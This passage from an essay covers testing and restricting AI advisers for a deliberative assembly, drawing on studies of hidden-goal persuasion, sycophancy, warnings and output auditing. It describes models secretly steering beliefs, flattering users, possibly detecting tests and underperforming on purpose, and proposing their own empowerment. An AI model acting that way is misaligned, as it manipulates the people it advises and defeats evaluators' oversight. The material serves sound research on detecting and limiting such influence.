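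Each part of this design has a precedent. *JANUS* compared what a model wrote with and without a goal. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured how hidden goals affect people. In that study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden goal, such as encouraging risky investments, while others had a benevolent one or none. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) randomly assigned people to groups that differed only in the AI help they received, including a recommendation alone, evidence without a recommendation, and no AI help.

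Giving the model a goal in its instructions may not be enough, because it might not try very hard to get around the restriction. The developer should also train both versions to move opinions through the permitted outputs. The test then deliberately exposes participants to a skilled manipulator, so they need to consent beforehand and be told the truth afterwards, as in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

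### How many participants

The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *d*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of participants' answers, a measure of how widely they vary, and *d* is the smallest leak worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no leak. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a leak of size *d*, which statisticians call 80% power.

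A standard deviation of 25 points is realistic. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) studied 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Among those who got no help in spotting the manipulation, beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, with a standard deviation of 25.

| Leak to detect | People per group | People in all five groups | Votes at stake |
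|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 392 | 1,960 | 16 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 12,250 | 6 |
| 0.5 points | 39,200 | 196,000 | 2 |

The last column shows the difference in votes for the project between the two versions, assuming that the 200 members' support follows a bell curve centred near 50, also with a standard deviation of 25, and that everyone above 50 votes yes. A leak of only 2 points could change the result of a close vote.

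The assembly has too few members to run the test on them. With 100 people in each of two groups, the test would reliably detect only leaks of about 10 points or more.

A test that finds no gap doesn't prove there is no leak. With 392 people per group, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points, so a test could still measure a gap of zero if the leak were 3 points. The assembly should decide beforehand how large a leak it can tolerate, and accept the adviser only if the whole range of plausible values is below that limit.

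### Reading an invented result

Suppose the evaluator tests three pairs of advisers, with 392 people in each group.

| Adviser | Gap between opposite goals | Influence removed | Votes at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 20 points | – | 62 |
| Facts only | 14 points | 30% | 44 |
| Numbers only | 5 points | 75% | 16 |

The 20-point gap would justify refusing to let a single open-ended adviser talk to every member unless the assembly had strong independent evidence about the adviser's goals.

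The 14-point gap would not justify relying on a facts-only rule. The restriction may have helped, but most of the influence remains. Even the 6-point improvement is uncertain, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Comparing two gaps takes more people than measuring one, and the evaluator would need about 545 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. The clerks could take over the wording and order of the facts before another test.

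The 5-point gap could be small enough to allow using the numbers-only adviser for a decision that members expect to pass or fail by a wide margin. It would be too large for a close vote, especially since the true gap could plausibly be from 1.5 to 8.5 points. The evaluator should also check which numbers differed. If one version used a discount rate of 1.4% and the other used 5.5%, members could set the rate themselves and repeat the test.

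A bias shared by both versions of the adviser cancels out of the gap between their groups, but comparing those groups with the one that had no adviser can reveal it. Suppose support averages 45 in the group without an adviser, and 60 and 46 in the two facts-only groups. Then even the adviser that opposes the project left its group slightly more favourable than people who had no advice. The facts may really support the project, or the model may have a bias that neither instruction removed. Repeating the test with a model from a different maker would help to distinguish the two explanations, unless both models have the same bias.

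### What to measure besides the vote

The evaluator should ask participants to write down their reasons. Readers who don't know which adviser each participant used should then sort the answers into reasons that others can check, such as "the pilots came in under budget," and deference to the adviser, such as "the AI recommended it." If a restriction produces many deferential answers, it has limited the AI's arguments without making participants less dependent on the adviser.

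A short quiz can test understanding. It should include facts that count against the participant's own choice, since a slanted adviser may teach one side's case very well. Practice projects with known outcomes can show whether people have become better judges or merely readier to approve. Someone who approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones distinguishes them about as well as someone who approves 90% of the good and 34% of the bad, but the second person is much more willing to say yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* measures this willingness with

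*c* = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)],

where *H* is the share of good cases a person accepts, *F* is the share of bad cases they accept, and *Z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The first person scores 0 and the second about −0.43, and a lower score means more willingness to approve.

A real decision is also more informative than a rating. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with an AI system or another person. Neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. An evaluator who measured only opinions might therefore overestimate a leak's effect on decisions.

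The evaluator should question participants again several weeks later, because some effects of AI persuasion have faded over months while others have lasted.

Before revealing the hidden goal, the evaluator should ask participants what they think the adviser was trying to achieve, as Smith and colleagues did. But people who notice a slant don't necessarily resist it. In that experiment, some participants saw live notices that named the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. The notices reduced trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but intention to follow its advice by only 0.52. Even with the notices, fewer than 5% of participants' messages challenged the chatbot's motives. Participants who challenged them more often were not reliably less likely to move towards its goal.

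### Comparing restriction with a warning

If a short warning protects people as well as a restriction does, the assembly can keep a more useful adviser. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed a political issue with an AI system instructed to change their view. Some first read a paragraph saying that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

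Warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48.1%, with a 95% interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. Trust in AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

The reduction looks smaller when measured in points. Orchinik and Rand found an average reduction of 2.06 points across topics, about a quarter of the average 8.42-point shift without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.42-point figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. It may also include some ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale, because the AI usually argued against people's starting position. The warning clearly helped, but the estimate of "about half" is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The work has not yet been peer reviewed.

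For comparison, limiting an AI system to human debaters' length and pace cut its persuasive effect by about 30%. The experiments used different topics and models, so we can't tell from them which measure works better. The evaluator should add two pairs whose users read the warning, one open-ended and one restricted. The test should also include an adviser with no hidden goal, because a warning does harm if it makes people ignore good advice.

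Stronger interventions exist. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who first role-played a language model being trained had 42% lower odds of being persuaded, which would turn a 50% chance into about 37%. The live notices tested by Smith and colleagues cut the shift from 15.3 points to 3.3, but they relied on the chatbot reporting its own tactics, which an adviser with a real hidden goal would not do. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels barely matched those of human readers.

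### Why the measured leak may be too small

A test with today's models gives at best a lower bound on what a stronger one could do under the same restriction. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment on nine controversial topics in which more capable models tended to be more persuasive. A stronger model might choose better facts, or use the permitted outputs in a way that nobody has thought of. It might also detect the test and deliberately perform below its ability. A pass is therefore weaker evidence about future advisers than about the one tested, and the assembly has to repeat the test whenever it changes models.

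Online participants also differ from members who have months to deliberate. Members can consult staff, hear opponents and notice when an answer doesn't fit the evidence, all of which may weaken a leak. But they can also return to the adviser every day and repeat its claims to each other, which may strengthen it.

Letting participants deliberate together would be more realistic, but it makes the test far larger because people who talk to each other stop being independent. The required number rises by a factor of

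1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the size of each deliberating group and *ρ* measures how similar its members' answers become. If *ρ* is 0.1, groups of ten need 1.9 times as many people, or about 745 for each version of the adviser instead of 392. Full assemblies of 200 would need 20.9 times as many, which is about 41 assemblies for each version. Small groups are the practical choice.

Small leaks can also accumulate. If each of 20 answers shifts support by half a point and the effects add up, the total shift is 10 points. A test of a single answer would almost certainly miss a half-point shift, so the evaluator should test the whole consultation. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) similarly argues that an influence too small to notice in one person can matter when the same system advises millions.

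### Weaker models in place of people

*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* proposes testing safeguards on language models instead of people. A developer would keep a weaker model fixed as a stand-in for a human and train a stronger one to steer it towards chosen outcomes. Researchers could then run thousands of conversations cheaply and without exposing anyone to a dangerous persuader.

The proposal's author doubts that the results would carry over to people, because the stronger model would probably learn inputs that exploit quirks of the weaker one and might not work on a person in an ordinary long conversation. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* still calls this setup the "least bad test-bed" its author knows of.

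Chen, Chen and Li (2026) provide evidence for the doubt in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*. They used posts from a forum where people state an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones and asked eight models to judge each reply as if they were the original poster. The models were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. No judge could be perfect, because a reply that fails with one poster might have convinced another. But the models agreed with each other considerably more than with the humans, so using several models as stand-ins for people would not remove the error.

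Models predict changes in a person's belief better when they can read the whole conversation and know the person's starting belief. Shen and colleagues found correlations of 0.38–0.46 between predicted and actual changes, which is useful but accounts for only about 14–21% of the variation between people. The results also depend on the simulated human. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that changing it altered the ranking of AI persuaders.

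Stand-ins are therefore better for finding possible leaks than for measuring them. If the stronger model learns to signal through the order of its citations, the designer can impose a fixed order without waiting for a human trial. The adviser still needs a human trial even if the stronger model finds no way to signal.

### Looking for slant in the outputs alone

Once the adviser is in use, the assembly can't give it opposite goals and may have only its answers to examine. Searching those answers for persuasive techniques won't help much. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and found such techniques in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, though the models weren't instructed to persuade.

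The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which honest advisers also use. Shen and colleagues also scored their conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Almost none of the scores tracked how much people's beliefs changed, and the strongest correlation was only 0.14.

Comparing an adviser's answers over time works better. Kröger and Barkett (*Don't Change My View*, 2025) collected a model's answers to a set of questions, added hidden instructions that gave it a religious or political slant, and collected a second batch. A program converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and compared the averages of the two batches. It then repeatedly shuffled answers between the batches to estimate how often chance would produce a difference that large. The method classified 95–100% of cases correctly, including those where the model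 was unchanged.

It is so sensitive that even a typing error in the hidden instructions can trigger an alarm. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) offers a test that can be adjusted to ignore small changes and needs only hundreds of questions. Both methods require an adviser that is unbiased at the start, because one that favoured the project from its first day would still match its own earlier answers.

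Mirrored questions can catch some of these cases. Camargo suggests asking a system to compare brand A with brand B, then B with A, and checking whether it keeps preferring the same brand. The assembly could describe the same project twice and change only the name of the company that would build it. This might reveal that an adviser favours its maker's bid, but it wouldn't detect an adviser that favours the project whoever builds it.

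Evaluators who find a slant in an adviser's answers may still be unable to identify its source. Camargo shows that a neutral model with a hidden filter can produce the same pattern of answers as a slanted model without one. Auditors can detect more if they can inspect the system itself. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) altered models' internal representations of particular concepts and often found substantial bias where tests of outputs had found little. The assembly should hire the adviser only if auditors have this access. It should also require a cryptographic record of the model, instructions and filters in use, so that the clerks can confirm that members are consulting the system the evaluators tested.

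## Whether restricted advisers can compete with unrestricted ones

An assembly can demand audits only if somebody will sell it a restricted adviser that its members will keep using. There is a simple argument that this won't happen. An open-ended adviser can explain, suggest and reassure, so people will find it more useful and more pleasant. The users, firms and states that adopt one will do better than those that don't, and restricted advisers will disappear.

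### Tools and agents

The best-known argument of this kind is about a different restriction. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to a person. He called this a tool, as distinct from an agent, which would also carry out the plan.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons why agents will displace tools. The first is economic. People want to be at their destination, and directions are only a substitute for being taken there. A human who approves every step also slows the process. If human decisions take half the time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. The second reason is that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, how long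 to think and which experiment to run next. Gwern adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only communicating, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

The record to 2026 supports Gwern's forecast about products. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described its models as moving "beyond chat into more agentic use cases", and in February 2026 they presented GPT-5.3-Codex as a general-purpose coding agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning against superintelligence, says AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

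The argument about intelligence has less force against a restricted adviser, because a rule about outputs leaves the system free to search, run code and choose its data before it answers. It can act as an agent in its research and still send the assembly only one number. That freedom has its own dangers. Even a system that only proposes plans may propose more freedom for itself. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal uses every resource well, including the AI system. If an assembly asks how to run the project cheaply, the adviser might therefore recommend that the assembly put it in charge.

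The economic argument does apply, because checking takes time. Suppose the adviser reviews the literature in one hour, and the panel and clerks need 90 hours to check its work. A faster adviser could save at most one hour of the 91, while dropping the checks would save 90. A trading firm would have to drop them or go bankrupt. An assembly deciding about the next century can wait two weeks, although its members may feel that they can't.

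Gwern's point that agents can do everything tools can do seems to apply here too, since an open-ended adviser can always answer "yes" and stop. But a suspicious listener may trust an answer less when the adviser was free to say more. The prosecutor's reports swayed the judge only because the prosecutor couldn't depart from his reporting rule. Members who distrust each other might likewise accept a figure from an adviser that can't argue for it, but ignore the same figure at the end of an essay.

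### What users choose

Many users seem to like advisers that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took either their side or the opposite one. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

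Participants also preferred the flattering chatbot to the critical one. In the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8–9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were about equally likely to describe either chatbot as objective or fair.

However, neither chatbot was neutral. The researchers instructed the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared telling users they were right with telling them they were wrong, and an adviser that took no side might have scored above, below or between the two. In a separate experiment, a flat, machine-like tone did not weaken the effect of flattery on people's judgements, so restricting tone alone would achieve little.

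Users' preference for agreement can influence how a model is trained. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to this behavior. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

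Both sides of the argument can cite this episode. Users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts, as pessimists would expect. But OpenAI withdrew a version that had done well in its own user trial, presumably because of the harm to users and to its reputation. Users still remained attached to the model. They protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

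The evidence on whether people prefer recommendations to neutral information is less direct. OpenAI reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in a March 2026 update and said the changes reflected user feedback. It had also shortened one model's thinking time in January, after seeing that users preferred faster responses. Clients of genetic counsellors often ask for a recommendation. This suggests that a restricted adviser would annoy people, but it doesn't show how many would stop using it. The assembly could find out by giving members both kinds of adviser for a month and counting the questions each adviser receives.

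Flattery also works less well in public. An adviser talking privately to 200 members can tell each of them that their instincts are sound. If everyone hears the same answer, whatever pleases the project's supporters will displease its opponents.

### What developers' own rules allow

Some developers already instruct their chatbots to withhold opinions. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, forbids an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis as steering (OpenAI, 2025). On most moral questions, the assistant should describe the relevant laws, norms and perspectives without taking a stance, but it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. OpenAI's summaries of its December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to this rule.

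The rule is only a default. In one Model Spec example, a company that builds a product on the model instructs it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies, although the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT itself, it must not let third parties introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Users can also ask for persuasion. If someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the approved response argues for taxes, and the Model Spec treats declining to argue as a violation.

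The Model Spec's advice on investment shows how hard it is to inform without recommending. The assistant should give information on financial matters but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. In the approved answer to a user who asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme, the model says it can't give direct financial advice, then adds that most people do better with broad index funds than with individual stocks, which is sensible but is still advice. The Model Spec gives a flat refusal as an example of a violation.

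Anthropic has also told its Claude models to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, Fortune (2025) reports. On Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The test rewards a model for treating opposing requests alike, so a model that wrote strong essays for both sides could get a perfect score. *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have, warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

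These rules discourage a chatbot from giving verdicts but put few limits on its arguments, length or choice of material. A yes-or-no adviser is limited in nearly the opposite way, since it can give a verdict but no argument. A member who asks a chatbot under these rules how much a future family's claim should count will get a survey of views and, if she then asks for it, the strongest case for one side.

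### Products, factions and societies

"Competition" can mean three different things here, and restriction does not do equally well in each.

In a consumer market, where people choose for themselves, a restricted adviser will probably lose most customers to unrestricted ones. But it doesn't need a market of its own, because a developer can sell the assembly the same model it sells everyone else, with a filter that passes only permitted outputs. The assembly needs only one willing supplier, and the restricted version will improve whenever the ordinary one does.

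Factions inside the assembly are a harder problem. Suppose 85 members firmly support the project, 75 firmly oppose it and 40 are undecided. Approval requires 101 votes. The official adviser is restricted. If the two sides' speeches are equally good, the undecided members split evenly. Suppose also that a faction that gets its speeches from an open-ended adviser wins five more undecided votes than it otherwise would.

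| Votes for the project | Opponents write their own speeches | Opponents use an open-ended adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters write their own speeches | 105 | 100 |
| Supporters use an open-ended adviser | 110 | 105 |

If only the opponents use an unrestricted adviser, the project fails by one vote. Because of the restriction, whichever faction was willing to look elsewhere then has the best arguments. Supporters can protect themselves by using an unrestricted adviser too, and since this never loses either faction votes, both probably will. The total then returns to 105, but AI systems have written the arguments on both sides.

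That outcome is still safer than letting one open-ended adviser talk privately to all 200 members. Everyone hears a speech, knows which side it comes from and can answer it. A time limit on speeches also removes some of the advantage AI persuaders get from length. The danger is greatest when only one faction can afford the better system, or when both use the same system and its maker's slant affects both sides' speeches. The assembly could therefore pay for an open-ended adviser for each faction, from different makers, and keep the restricted adviser to check their claims. If a speaker says that every similar project has failed, any member could ask the restricted adviser for a yes-or-no answer with a source.

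How much a restriction puts a society at a disadvantage to others depends on how much of national life it covers. If a country restricted AI so widely that its economy grew by 1.5% a year instead of 2%, it would be about 39% poorer after a century than it could have been. A restriction that applies only when the assembly deliberates about values might delay one project by a year, while engineers and companies keep using agents.

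Even a short delay could matter in a race. One country might spend two years deciding what to do with a powerful technology while its rival asks an AI system and acts within a week. If the first to act can shut the other out, the careful country's conclusions will make no difference. Goldhaber hopes that governments with trustworthy advisers will see that they all gain from avoiding such races, but worries that trusted advisers may take longer to build than merely smarter ones. Restricting advisers might help governments a little in recognizing this shared interest, because a government can check a rival's proof or calculation more easily than it can trust an essay by the rival's AI. Restriction can't help a country whose rivals have no interest in checking.

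### Human advisers who may not recommend

The pessimistic argument would also predict that human institutions lose their audience if they inform without recommending. Several have lasted for decades.

The US Congressional Budget Office, which Congress created in 1974, estimates what proposed laws would cost and makes no policy recommendations. Federal law requires an estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, so Congress uses the office whether or not members enjoy its reports. Congress is also split between two hostile parties. Each expects to be in the minority again and wants figures that the other will find hard to dismiss.

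Both parties have accused the Congressional Budget Office of slant. The Obama administration disputed its 2014 estimate that a higher minimum wage would cost about 500,000 jobs, and Republicans attacked its 2017 estimate that a health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured. A subtler problem is that the client can set the question. In June 2025, the office estimated that the Senate's tax bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with existing law. Against a baseline that Senate Republicans preferred, in which expiring tax cuts simply continued, the same bill reduced deficits by about $0.5 trillion. The office's estimates also usually cover ten years, so the assembly's project would show up as ten years of spending with no benefits.

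The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988, aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Governments commission its reports and approve the summaries line by line. Oil exporters and small island states both take part, so neither can easily disown the result. The same procedure lets governments remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014 they cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from one summary. A report can also make a technology look like a normal part of climate policy without recommending it. The researchers Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argue that the IPCC did this for large-scale removal of carbon from the air, an unproven technology, by relying on scenarios that included it.

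Courts restrict expert witnesses more directly. In US federal criminal trials, an expert may not give an opinion on whether the defendant had the state of mind that the crime requires, such as knowing that a car contained drugs. Judges can exclude testimony that breaks the rule, and the other side's lawyers can cross-examine the expert. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), a woman caught driving drugs across the border said she hadn't known about them. A government expert testified that in most cases the driver knows. The Supreme Court allowed this by six votes to three because he had spoken about most drivers, not about her. This is discouraging for anyone worried about leaks, because the jury could easily infer the conclusion he was forbidden to state.

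Experts also lean towards whoever pays them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than those who believed they were working for the defence.

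None of these advisers had to be anyone's preferred source, because a statute, a body with opposed members or a judge keeps each of them in place, while lobbyists, campaigners and lawyers remain free to argue. A restricted AI adviser could similarly serve as a source that all sides share. Its reputation would need monitoring, though, because a slant from a trusted official adviser may do more harm than the same slant from a faction's adviser. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective.

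### Ways to hold a restriction in place

Procurement is the easiest place to start, because the assembly can write the permitted outputs into its contract and run the filter on its own computers. Governments already use their buying power over AI in a related way. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes a US executive order of July 2025 that requires "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking" from AI systems bought by federal agencies. The order concerns political slant and doesn't limit the form of answers. It also lets the government of the day define neutrality, which is a risk. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reads Anthropic's work on even-handedness as a response to current political demands. An assembly should instead specify outputs that a clerk can check, such as "a number and a source".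 But the contract would bind only the official adviser, so factions could still buy unrestricted ones.

Law can also restrict the factions' advisers, though current law does so only in limited cases. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An adviser that picks true facts to suit its maker would probably escape the ban, since somebody would have to prove both the technique and the harm. The Act also classes as high-risk those systems meant to influence how people vote in elections or referendums, but the duties for that class don't apply yet, and a vote inside an assembly is neither an election nor a referendum.

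Some laws limit what AI may advise on. Illinois, for example, banned AI therapy in 2025 but lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative tasks. The ban works because the state already licenses therapists. No one needs a license to give advice about what people today owe future generations, and a law against giving it would restrict political speech.

The factions could agree to use only the restricted adviser. In the example, though, the opponents could win by breaking the agreement, and nobody can reliably tell who drafted a speech. The agreement is more likely to hold if the same factions will face each other in many later votes and cheating tends to be discovered. A more realistic agreement would require each faction to publish its conversations with its adviser before the vote. A faction that published nothing would invite suspicion.

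The assembly could also restrict advisers only at the final stage. For most of the deliberation, members would use any adviser they liked, and so get the distinctions and neglected considerations that a restricted adviser can't supply. They would then meet for a week without phones, consulting only the fact pool, the restricted adviser and each other. Enforcing this for 200 people would be far easier than enforcing a restriction in their homes for a year, and cardinals choosing a pope accept stricter conditions.

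A week is too short for earlier persuasion to wear off, however. In the debater experiments, most of the AI's effect on opinions had gone after five to ten months, and no assembly will isolate its members for that long. The final week would stop an adviser from answering each new doubt as it arose and would give members time to test their arguments on people who disagree. But members could still arrive with a conviction that an open-ended adviser had given them months before, and might by then think of it as their own.
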